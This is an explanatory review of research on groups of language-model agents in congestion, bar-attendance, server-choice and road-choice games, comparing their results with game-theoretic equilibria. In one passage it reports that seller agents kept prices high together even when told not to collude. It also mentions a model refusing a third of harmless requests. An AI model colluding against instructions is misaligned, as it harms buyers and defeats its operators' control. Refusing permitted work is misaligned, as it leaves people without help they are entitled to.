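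Agents running newer models can still all make the same choice at the same time. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) showed 16 copies of a current OpenAI model how many requests each of two servers had received. All 16 started on the same server, and every agent that failed to get a place then switched to the other.

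### A bar without payoffs

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, gave their agents much more freedom. Twenty GPT-4o agents moved around a 50-by-50 grid with a bar in the middle and could send short messages to others within five squares. The researchers set no task or payoffs and did not reveal how many agents were in the bar. Agents inside learned only whether it was comfortable or crowded. It became crowded when 12 of the 20 were there.

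The agents still went to the bar. In all ten runs of 1,000 steps, attendance climbed to about 12 and then tended to settle slightly above that, so the bar was usually a little too full. This attendance can't be compared with an equilibrium, because without payoffs we can't determine what an agent would gain by leaving.

The agents seemed to respond to crowding. Those inside stayed where they were in 76.5 percent of steps when the bar was comfortable and in 42.4 percent when it was crowded. Those outside stayed where they were in 39.0 percent of steps when it was comfortable and in 81.2 percent when it was crowded. The outside figures are weaker evidence because those agents could learn about the crowd only from messages. The bar was also crowded mainly late in a run, when the agents still outside may have been the ones that tended to stay put.

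The 20 agents started identical but developed lasting differences. Some never entered the bar. In one run, an agent repeatedly left when the bar was crowded to make room for others. When the bar first became crowded, agents that had already been inside for a long time were more likely to stay.

GPT-4o may have read about the El Farol problem, including its 60 percent threshold, during training. Takata and colleagues checked for this by calling the place just "Bar", and the agents' behavior did not fundamentally change. The agents' attraction to the bar also seems to have come from training, because they did not gather in the same way when the bar was replaced with a library.

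### A random benchmark and an equilibrium

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reported much worse results from much smaller groups. In 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, three or four agents decided whether to request one unit of a shared resource, such as electricity or bandwidth. The agents knew the number of players N and the capacity C, saw total demand in the last five to ten rounds, and could not communicate.

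The main comparison used four agents and a capacity of two. Larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds, and smaller ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8 percent. If each agent had requested a unit at random with probability C/N, here one half, they would have overloaded it in 31.25 percent of rounds. Mori and Johnson conclude that the agents did worse than coin flips and that the more capable ones did worst.

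Mori and Johnson chose C/N as a safety standard because it makes average demand equal to capacity. It is not the Nash prediction, and they acknowledge that agents seeking the highest payoff, as theirs were told to do, may behave differently. An agent that made a request scored +1 if total demand was within capacity and −1 if it was not. The scores were reversed for an agent that held back, so staying out was also risky, unlike in the standard market entry game.

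Suppose that each of the other three agents makes a request with probability p. An agent that makes a request wins if at most one of the others does. An agent that holds back wins only if all three others make requests. If exactly two do, it loses either way, because its own request would cause an overload, and holding back is the losing choice when there is none. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium the two chances of winning are equal:

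(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³.

The solution is p = 0.65. Overload happens when three or four agents make requests, which has a probability of 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴, or 57 percent.

The pure equilibria have either two or three requests. With two, the agents that hold back lose, and with three, the agents that make requests lose. In both cases, a losing agent would still lose if it alone switched, so it has nothing to gain by switching. The table compares these outcomes with the results.

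| Four agents, capacity of two | Rounds with overload | Winners per round |
|---|---|---|
| Random requests with probability C/N | 31% | 1.25 |
| Symmetric mixed equilibrium | 57% | 1.11 |
| Pure equilibrium with two requests | 0% | 2 |
| Pure equilibrium with three requests | 100% | 1 |
| Smaller models | 53.8% | Not reported |
| Larger models | 72.5% | Not reported |

The smaller models overloaded the resource about as often as agents in the symmetric mixed equilibrium would, and the larger models did so more often. If the larger models' agents chose independently and with the same probability, each made a request about 74 percent of the time. At that rate, any one of them would have won more often by holding back (41 percent of rounds) than by making requests (17 percent).

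Coin flips would have produced more winners than the mixed equilibrium, but they are not stable, because an agent facing three coin-flippers wins half the time by making a request and only one time in eight by holding back. Agents that each pursue their own score should therefore be expected to make requests more often than the C/N benchmark. The resulting overloads can still do harm. Someone running a power grid would want the overload rate well below 57 percent, and equilibrium play would not achieve that.

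The overload rate also can't show whether a group is in equilibrium; testing that requires the individual choices. Suppose two of four agents always make requests and one never does. The fourth loses whether or not it makes a request, so it can't gain by switching, and neither can the others. The overload rate then equals the fourth agent's probability of making a request, which can be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

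Mori and Johnson describe those choices by sorting 154 agents from all 43 runs into three clusters. The largest cluster held nearly half of the agents, who made requests in 84.5 percent of rounds on average. The other two each held about a quarter of the agents, who averaged 58.6 percent in one and 20.0 percent in the other. Three agents in the least active cluster never obtained a unit in 100 rounds. Mori and Johnson call the clusters tribes, but the agents could not identify or contact one another, and the researchers chose the number of clusters.

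The clusters and the headline figure also can't both describe the same runs. In the large-model runs with four players, 19 of the 20 agents fell into the middle cluster, whose members took part in an overload in 21 percent of rounds on average. But an overload requires at least three of the four agents, so if 72.5 percent of rounds had overloads, the average agent must have taken part in overloads in at least 54 percent of rounds.

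### Personality prompts

Much of the difference between agents came from the prompts. Mori and Johnson gave most of their agents a personality, and in some runs every agent had the same one. The next table shows overload rates for three agents running on larger models, with a capacity of one.

| Personality | Part of the description | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | Prefers to stay home when in doubt | 25% |
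| Contrarian | Does the opposite of what most people will do | 70% |
| Trend-follower | Believes that patterns repeat | 81% |
| Optimist | Expects that the bar won't be too crowded | 89% |

Random requests with probability C/N would cause overload in 26 percent of rounds. An agent that makes a request wins if neither of the other two makes one, and an agent that holds back wins if both of the others make requests. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each agent therefore makes a request with probability 1/2, and overload occurs in 50 percent of rounds. The risk-averse agents matched the safety benchmark but made fewer requests than agents in the mixed equilibrium would, and the optimists made far more. If the optimists chose independently, one that held back would have won about 63 percent of the time, and one that made a request about 4 percent.

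Mori and Johnson attribute high overload to agents that reason alike and therefore move together, but their own measure of diversity does not support this for the groups in the table. It implies typical correlations of about 0.06 to 0.14 between two agents' choices over time, compared with 0.19 in a control group that tossed coins, where any correlation was due to chance. The optimists each made too many requests in nearly every round, as the prompt had encouraged, rather than surging and retreating together.

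Independent randomness would reduce swings caused by correlated choices, but it does little to correct a shared bias. In some of the runs, the software randomly reversed 15 percent of the agents' decisions, but this can't bring demand down to capacity if the agents nearly always decide to make a request.

The two percentages make the comparison between larger and smaller models look stronger than it is. Mori and Johnson warn that model size may not explain the gap, because personalities and the method of adding randomness also varied between runs. They give no margins of error.

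Single-round tests do not show that larger or newer models generally do worse. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (*Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, 2026) had copies of the same model play each other and compared their joint payoff with that of the worst symmetric equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat this benchmark in nearly all types of two-player games. Several small open models fell far below it when the players needed to choose different actions. But size did not predict success among the 11 open models, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters.

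In congestion games between teams of two or three agents with two actions each, eight of the 11 open models fell below the benchmark. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test Gemini or GPT in teams because of the cost, so their success in pairs may not carry over to larger groups.

### Seven very small models

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) reported experiments in which seven agents shared a resource with a capacity of one to six. He concluded that using different models and letting the agents learn increased overload when capacity was below about half the number of agents and reduced it when capacity was above that.

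These agents have little in common with the ones described so far. They ran on GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and on similar models with 124 to 410 million parameters. The models never saw the rules and did not choose an action. They received a string of digits, such as 3, 1, 2, 4, showing how many agents had made requests in recent rounds, and predicted the next digit. Separate software added up the probabilities of all the digits that were within capacity. If f is this forecast probability that there will be room, the software made a request with probability

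pf + (1 − p)(1 − f),

where p is the agent's "disposition". With p at 1, an agent follows the forecast, so it makes a request 80 percent of the time if f is 0.8. With p at 0, it does the opposite and makes a request 20 percent of the time. Learning consisted of small random changes to p, also made by the software. In one version further code grouped agents with similar dispositions into tribes.

The formula helps explain why the change came at one half. In the learning experiments, Johnson spaced the seven starting dispositions evenly from 0 to 1, so they averaged 0.5. If all seven models make the same forecast, expected demand is 3.5, regardless of the forecast or the capacity. Such a group will usually overload a resource with a capacity of one or two, but seldom one with a capacity of five or six.

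Learning does not seem to have moved the groups far from this starting point. With tribes and a capacity of one, overload occurred in 91.5 percent of rounds. Seven agents tossing fair coins would cause overload in 94 percent of rounds, and seven agents playing the symmetric mixed equilibrium would cause it in 37 percent. When capacity was ample, demand in the groups with tribes stayed at around three or four, so overload was low partly because the groups left capacity unused.

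The best result under scarcity came from a calculated benchmark in which each agent independently makes a request with probability C/N, though Johnson describes this population as identical models. Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to run identical cheap software. To match the benchmark, that software would have to know both numbers and have each car request a charger independently with probability 2/7.

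Johnson's experiment is better evidence about his rule for adjusting dispositions than about how current language models behave. Even the smallest model that Sinishaw and colleagues tested has more than twice as many parameters as Johnson's largest, and it can read a set of rules and reply with a choice. Johnson argues that very small models are realistic because cars and medical devices may have to decide without an internet connection, which may be true of some devices.

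### Seeing what other agents did

People in Duffy and Hopkins's experiment reached a lasting pure equilibrium only when they could see who had entered. Ilami and Heydari (2026) found that similar information made language-model agents worse off (*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*).

Ilami and Heydari had ten copies of Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, play a bar game for 20 rounds. Agents that went to the bar each earned 10 points if six or fewer went, but lost 2 if more did. Staying home earned 1 point. After each round, every agent learned the total attendance. The researchers then added links that let an agent see the past choices of specific other agents, up to all 90 possible links.

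They measured the group's earnings over the whole game, counting later rounds slightly less. The equilibrium figures in the table follow from the payoffs.

| Behavior | Group's earnings |
|---|---|
| Pure equilibrium, with six agents at the bar every round | 821 |
| Qwen agents with no links | 192 |
| Qwen agents with 70 links | 154 |
| Symmetric mixed equilibrium | 128 |
| Everyone stays home every round | 128 |
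| Qwen agents with all 90 links | 125 |

Groups with 25 links earned 196, so a few links did no harm. Agents in groups with all 90 links earned slightly less than they would have by never going to the bar.

The 125 points are close to what the symmetric mixed equilibrium would yield. In that equilibrium, each agent goes with probability 0.71, average attendance is 7.1, and the bar is overcrowded in about two out of three rounds. But a group that alternated between ten visitors and three or four would earn about as much, so earnings alone can't show that the agents played the equilibrium.

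Judging from their individual choices, the agents seem to have overreacted. On average, an agent moved away from what the agents it observed had just done, which is sensible in a congestion game. But if many agents respond to the same crowded evening at once, the next one is too empty. Ilami and Heydari's explanation is that links couple the agents' choices more tightly. In contrast, they found that more links generally helped or made no difference in games where the group gains by agreeing or by sharing discoveries.

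Earnings also depended on which agents saw which others. With 40 links in each network, groups earned 163 when a few agents were at the center and 110 when the agents formed two clusters with little contact between them.

Ilami and Heydari's prompt encouraged agents to go to the bar, telling them that going was "usually the better choice" and that they should stay home only if they expected too many others. The researchers chose this wording and the threshold of seven after trial runs because the combination made attendance fluctuate instead of leaving nearly everyone at home. Average attendance under this prompt therefore does not show how often Qwen agents would go under a neutral one. Comparisons between groups with different numbers of links are more reliable because all the groups received the same instructions.

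### Agents that cooperate

A shared tendency can also reduce demand. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents running on Google's Gemini Pro play games in which the players' interests only partly conflict. In one game, two agents each chose a quantity, and every unit earned its owner 15 minus the total quantity. In the Nash equilibrium, each agent chooses 5 and earns 25. If both choose 3.75, each earns 28.1, but either could then earn more by choosing a larger quantity.

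Both agents began at 5. In the second round one of them went down to 4, and the other followed. By the fifth round both were at 3.75, so the total was 7.5 instead of the equilibrium total of 10. The agents often mentioned fairness in their written reasoning. Cooperation weakened toward the end of the game, when the agents had few rounds left to benefit from it.

In the market entry game, a group earns the most when entrants fill only about half the capacity. The groups of 20 people that Sundali, Rapoport and Seale studied did not move toward that outcome. If language-model agents reached it, a forecast based on equilibrium would overestimate entry by about half the capacity.

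Yao and colleagues' other results make this less likely in a large market, where players often see only the total and not one another's choices. Agents that saw one another's choices cooperated, but agents that saw only the total did not. They behaved erratically, even though the total was all they needed to calculate their payoffs.

The prompts again partly shaped the results. When Yao and colleagues told agents to consider only the current round, play converged to the Nash equilibrium. In a second game, where agents bid for shares of a resource, the researchers explained how everyone could gain by bidding less and told the agents to bid low, match low bids and punish high ones. The agents' cooperation under these instructions shows that they could carry out such a plan, but it doesn't show that they would have thought of it themselves.

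Agents that set prices have reached similar outcomes with less help. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found that seller agents could come to keep prices high together without any explicit means of coordinating. Instructions not to collude often did not stop them. This behavior also depends on the setup. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), the same model kept prices high in one setup and played close to the Nash equilibrium in others.

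The effect of a cooperative tendency on total entry would also depend on how many agents share it. If five of 20 agents enter a market with a capacity of ten, each earns 11, and any other agent could raise its payoff from 1 to 9 by entering. In a mixed population, agents without the tendency would take the free places and bring entry back up toward capacity, but the places would stay empty if all 20 agents had it.

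## What happens when AI agents share a model and an input

All 20 agents in a market are most likely to share a tendency if they run on the same model and read the same prompt. A language model assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, and the software then draws one response at random according to those probabilities. Two copies given the same prompt assign the same probabilities, so their responses can differ only because the draws are random.

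*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) defines an algorithmic player this way. The chance that two copies choose the same action is the sum of the squared probabilities of each action. If a model always responds to a prompt the same way, its copies always match, which is the worst possible result in a game that rewards being different.

In a market entry game, let P be the probability that the model enters after reading a particular prompt. Copies that read this prompt choose independently, but P changes from one prompt to the next. If its average over many prompts is p, the correlation between two copies' choices is

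ρ = Var(P) / [p(1 − p)].

The correlation is 0 if P is 0.5 for every prompt, and 1 if P is 0 for half the prompts and 1 for the other half. Each agent enters half the time in both cases, but total entry varies more when P is further from 0.5 on each prompt.

Human groups coordinated partly because people differed, for example in their cutoffs and in how they reacted to a bad trip. Copies of a model given the same prompt have no such differences, so they can reach a pure equilibrium only by chance. In a repeated game, their prompts can diverge as each agent builds up its own history, which may be why the initially identical agents in Takata and colleagues' study began to behave differently.

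To measure how well models avoid giving the same answer, Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city or a color, and compared the answers in pairs. When rewarded for giving different answers, two copies of the same model still matched 27 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for two different models and 4 percent for two people. The models' written reasoning often mentioned the need for an obscure answer, but copies of the same model too often picked the same one.

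### Nine jobs and two servers

In their server experiment, Ezaki and colleagues measured how much this harms a group that shares limited capacity. Each agent had one job to finish before a deadline. Server A could serve six requests per round and server B two. If a server received more requests than it could handle, it served a random selection of them.

Server A had broken down and recovered, but the status report still listed it as unavailable. Software made the agents' early choices, so every group reached the last round with nine unfinished jobs and one attempt left for each. The agents could tell that A was working again because they saw a record of a successful request to it in the previous round and knew that it would keep working once it had recovered. They also knew both servers' capacities, but they did not know that nine agents remained.

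The group could finish at most eight jobs. In a pure equilibrium, seven agents choose A and two choose B. Each agent at A then succeeds with probability 6/7, which would fall to 2/3 if it switched to B. The two at B are certain to succeed.

Nine copies with the same prompt can't divide up these roles, so they do best when each chooses A with probability 0.74. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each chooses A with probability 0.81, and the group finishes slightly fewer jobs. The equilibrium probability is higher because each agent considers only its own job, and when the others choose A with probability 0.74, A still offers slightly better odds than B.

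| Behavior in the last round | Requests to A | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Pure equilibrium | 78% | 8 |
| Best common probability | 74% | 7.40 |
| Symmetric mixed equilibrium | 81% | 7.29 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.5% | 6.04 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 100% | 6.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 6.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 6.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 32% | 4.88 |

Each model played in 24 groups of nine. Four of the five models sent nearly every request to A and left B idle. This is not an equilibrium, because each agent at A had a two-in-three chance of success and would have been certain to succeed if it alone had switched to B. Setting Sol and Opus to reason before answering did not prevent the crowding.

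The Gemini agents made the opposite mistake. On average, about three of the nine chose A, which had room for six, and about six chose B, which had room for two.

The record of A's success gave the agents accurate, useful information, but it did not always help the group. It raised Sol's average from 2.12 jobs to 6.00, because without it most agents stayed with B. Luna's agents sent 52 percent of their requests to A without the record and nearly all of them with it. Their average went from 6.29 jobs to 6.04, a difference that could be due to chance.

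Missing information does not seem to explain the crowding either. When Ezaki and colleagues told the agents that nine of them remained, all of Haiku's agents still chose A. With this information, Luna's agents chose A more often under one layout of the status report and less often under another, so the average effect was zero.

Crowding onto one server does no harm if that server has enough room. With six unfinished jobs instead of nine, or with a second attempt before the deadline, Haiku's agents still all chose A after seeing the record, and every job that could have been finished was finished.

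### The same numbers in different groups

Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number between 0 and 1 to each prompt, without saying what it was for. In one version, all nine agents in a group received the same number, and in the other, each received a different one. Both versions used the same 24 numbers, each in nine prompts, so the 216 prompts were identical and only their grouping differed.

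| Jobs completed | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different numbers within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol's agents chose A 160 times out of 216 when they shared a number and 158 times when their numbers differed. Groups with different numbers finished two more jobs on average, a difference that barely shows up in how often agents chose each server.

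In a separate test, Sol's agents never chose B when the number was below 0.7 and chose it about two thirds of the time when the number was higher. Agents that shared a number therefore tended to make the same choice. Seventeen of the 24 groups sent every request to A and finished six jobs, while the other seven sent most of their requests to B and finished between two and four. When the agents in a group had different numbers, about a quarter of them chose B, and nine groups finished all eight jobs.

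Sol's agents chose A 73 percent of the time when their numbers differed, close to the best common probability of 74 percent. The match may be a coincidence, since Ezaki and colleagues did not test whether Sol would use another cutoff if the servers had different capacities.

The remedy failed for some models. Haiku's agents ignored the number, and Luna's chose B only four times out of 216. In an earlier comparison, Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number.

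An explicit rule helped some models. Ezaki and colleagues told agents that drew a number below 0.22 to choose B and left the others free to decide. Haiku's average rose from 6.00 jobs to 7.33, but Luna's fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because more than half of the agents that were free to decide also chose B. When the rule told all the other agents to choose A, Sol and Haiku followed it exactly and averaged 7.46 jobs. The groups still did not always finish eight jobs, because the number of agents that drew below 0.22 varied. To finish eight every time, the agents would need assigned roles or another round to correct the split.

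### Predicting the group from its members

Equilibrium predicted total entry well when people played the basic market entry game, but poorly in the server experiment. Four models finished about 1.3 fewer jobs than the symmetric mixed equilibrium predicts, and Gemini finished 2.4 fewer.

Ezaki and colleagues could still predict the results closely by measuring how the agents responded to the prompt. They had 72 sets of conditions for the last round, each with 12 groups. For each set, they used 11 groups to estimate how often agents chose A, chose B or waited, then calculated how many jobs the twelfth group would finish if its members chose independently at those rates. They repeated this until they had made a prediction for each of the 12 groups.

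In 38 of the 72 sets, the choices never varied, so the prediction was trivial. In the other 34, the mean number of jobs differed from the prediction by only 0.056 on average and by at most 0.29.

The assumption that agents choose independently could easily have been wrong. If all nine agents had chosen A in half of the groups and B in the other half, the groups would have finished six jobs or two, an average of four, but a calculation that assumed independence would have given 6.4. The close match between predicted and actual averages therefore supports the idea that copies with the same prompt choose with the same probabilities but independently of one another. Ezaki and colleagues did not test how well the method predicts the spread between groups.

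The method needs recent measurements made with the exact prompt. Ezaki and colleagues ran the same prompt, without the success record, at different times, and Luna's agents chose A between 27 and 52 percent of the time.

In an earlier study, *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari first tested single agents, then used the results to predict how new groups would behave. Each group of four had to get the share of members taking part as close as possible to one third. The group's loss was the squared difference between the actual share and this target. The loss is 0.007 if one agent takes part and 0.111 if nobody does. If each agent takes part independently with probability 1/3, the average loss is 0.056.

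Each prompt also contained an irrelevant identifier, a very long random number. In tests of single agents, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to divide this number by the largest possible value and take part if the result was below one third. When each agent had a different identifier, this rule worked about as well as independent random choice.

When all four agents had the same identifier, average participation was still about right. But 91 percent of Sol's groups and 88 percent of Gemini's were unanimous, compared with 19 and 22 percent if the agents had chosen independently. The loss rose to 0.21 for Sol and 0.19 for Gemini, so the groups would have done better if nobody had ever taken part.

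Giving each agent a different identifier did not always help. Some common identifiers begin with the time of their creation, so identifiers created in the same millisecond start with the same digits. Agents with such identifiers all had low values, and more than 90 percent of them took part, so even the average was wrong.

Telling agents to choose at random and independently reduced the problem but did not remove it. With a shared identifier, 61 percent of Sol's groups (18 percent expected) and 69 percent of Gemini's (40 percent expected) were still unanimous.

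The rules found in single agents did not hold for every kind of input. When Sol's four agents were identified by the numbers 1 to 4, they took part in 92, 2, 100 and 34 percent of groups respectively, which the threshold rule did not predict. Across the study, Ezaki and colleagues fixed 89 predictions in advance, and 21 of them failed.

### A warning about other drivers

Agents can also crowd together when their prompts are only partly the same. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads for 60 days. If a share s of the drivers takes a road, the trip on it lasts 20 + 80s minutes. The average trip for the whole group lasts

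60 + 160(s − ½)² minutes,

so an even split is best. Each agent's prompt included its own last five trips and a phrase about how much it disliked delays, both of which could differ between agents. It also included a daily message that was the same for everyone.

| Daily message | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 |
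| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 |
| Each driver tosses a coin, for comparison | 60.8 |

Without a message, nearly all the agents changed roads every day. Each road carried about half the drivers on average over time, as equilibrium predicts, but on any given day almost everyone was on the same road.

With the warning, the agents settled on one road instead. About 96 percent of them used it, apparently because they expected the others to heed the warning. When 47 of the 50 were on that road, their trip took 95 minutes, and any one of them could have cut it to 26 by switching alone. They rarely switched, and the pattern was still there after 100 days. The shared warning outweighed each agent's own experience of long trips, which should have corrected the mistake.

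Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play in 12 groups of 20, where they could earn more with shorter trips. Six groups saw yesterday's travel times and averaged 62.0 minutes per trip. The other six saw the tip with the warning and averaged 61.8 minutes. Both averages are about what 20 people would get by choosing with coin tosses. Groups of 20 GPT agents given the same messages averaged 73 and 96 minutes, respectively.

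The warned people differed from one another much more than the agents did. On average they took the recommended road 51 percent of the time, but some nearly always followed the tip and others nearly always avoided it. The standard deviation between people was 27 percentage points, whereas chance would have produced 9 if everyone had been equally likely to follow the tip. People who followed the tip in the first half of the game usually did so in the second half too. Among the agents, 98 of 100 followed the tip less than 10 percent of the time.

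This fits the idea that differences between people kept the roads balanced, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of those differences. The comparison is also weaker because the people played for money and because every agent's prompt told it to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the agents to outguess one another.

Giving the warning to only some agents worked better than giving it to all or none. In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes when no agents were warned, 65 when five were warned and the rest saw travel times, and 95 when all 20 were warned. Agents that saw travel times chose the emptier road too often, while warned agents avoided it, so the two errors partly canceled each other out.

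In another 24 groups, people and warned agents shared the roads. The people knew that some players were AI agents, but not how many.

| AI agents among 20 players | People choosing yesterday's less crowded road | Average trip, people | Average trip, agents | Average trip, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 83% | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 91% | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

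People offset the agents' mistake by taking the road that the agents avoided. With ten agents, they could still balance the roads almost completely, but with 15, too few people were left. The average trip in those groups was within a minute of 70 minutes, the average if all 15 agents take one road and all five people take the other. The people gained from the agents' mistake, and the agents had the longest trips.

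Other models shifted in the same direction, but how far depended on the model and its settings. The warning added only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before answering, trips with the warning took 70 to 75 minutes. At its default reasoning setting, GPT-6 Luna got stuck on one road even with the tip alone.

The format of the shared information can matter as much as its content. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studies a game about moving in step around a circle. GPT agents moved together when they read summary numbers but not when they read the same information as a histogram. Claude agents did the reverse in one setting.

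### How far different models differ

Agents using models from several companies would vary more, but perhaps less than the number of companies suggests. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies.

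In later measurements, models from different companies also tended to fail on the same questions. Each correlation in the table is between the errors of two models.

| Source | Task | Related models | Models from different companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* | Mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | Harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) | Judging which of two answers is better | 0.40 | 0.42 |
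| Spiro (2026), *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasting events | Not reported | 0.77 |

Spiro tested older models, including GPT-4o, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range of correlation between human forecasters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and open-weight ones, so mixing models of different strength may add more variety than mixing models from different companies.

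The formula for the variance of a total implies that the average of N answers whose errors have a correlation of ρ is about as reliable as the average of N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models that made rough numerical estimates, so thirty such answers are equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones. For answers from the same model, the correlation was 0.91, so thirty are equivalent to 1.1.

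When the same study compared one model's answers to a single question, their errors were almost uncorrelated. As in the server experiment, the copies drew their answers separately, and the correlation across questions came from something they shared, a tendency to be wrong about the same questions in the same direction.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the risk that every model fails at once. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, and all 67 models failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent. Calculations based on the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail on about 2 percent.

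These studies mostly used questions with a correct answer, so they don't directly show how a mixed population would behave in a congested market. That behavior depends on which option each model chooses too often. In the server experiment, Haiku sent too many requests to A and Gemini sent too many to B. Six Haiku agents and three Gemini agents that kept to those rates would average about 7.7 finished jobs, more than nine identical agents could average with any common probability.

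In other cases, mixing models would make little difference. When the target in the participation study was a third or less, Sol and the Gemini models made the same choice for 91 to 95 percent of the identifiers. Ezaki and colleagues did not test mixed groups in either study.

### A few advisers instead of many players

If thousands of people ask the same few AI models what to do, it may be more useful to treat the models as the players. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory on this idea. In the theory, each of a few advisers tells its many clients how to play a game, the clients obey, and each adviser tries to maximize its clients' total earnings.

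Researchers have proved that shared advice changes the equilibrium of a game played once only if an adviser can influence more than one player in the same game. If one company advises only buyers and another only sellers, the outcomes are the same as if everyone decided alone. An adviser with clients on both sides considers how its clients affect one another.

An adviser's clients can do better or worse when the adviser has more of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In one version, one adviser has 90 percent of the clients and another has 10 percent. The large adviser's clients mostly meet each other, so it tells them to cooperate. The small adviser tells its clients to betray, and they do better on average. In a game that rewards players for being in the majority, the large adviser's clients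 do better.

The same reasoning applies to the market entry game with 20 players, a capacity of 10 and the usual payoffs. An adviser that sends one more client into the market lowers the payoff of its other clients there. If m players have entered and a of them are the adviser's clients, the adviser gains by sending another only if a is less than 10 − m − 1. The table gives the resulting pure equilibria when advisers have equal numbers of clients.

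| Advisers | Players who enter | Combined earnings of all 20 players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 70 |
| 2 | 6 or 7 | 68 or 62 |
| 5 | 8 or 9 | 52 or 38 |
| 20 | 9 or 10 | 38 or 20 |

With 20 advisers, each player has a separate one, and the result is the ordinary equilibrium. With fewer advisers, entry falls and the players earn more. A forecaster who assumed that each of the 20 players had a separate adviser, when there were only two advisers, would overestimate entry by about three players.

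Shaki and colleagues proved that if the game is repeated, patient advisers can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee on its own. Two advisers could therefore hold entry down to five. The proof was difficult mainly because advisers see what players do but not who advised them, so they can't immediately tell which adviser has broken the arrangement. In the proof, each adviser takes a turn under inspection and makes test moves at secret times, which eventually exposes any adviser that keeps breaking it.

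Shaki and colleagues present this as a possible future and do not claim that current systems behave this way. Real users can ignore advice or change advisers. In the server experiment, an adviser planning for all its clients would have sent seven jobs to A and two to B. The models did not do this, but Ezaki and colleagues had told each agent to look after only its own job.
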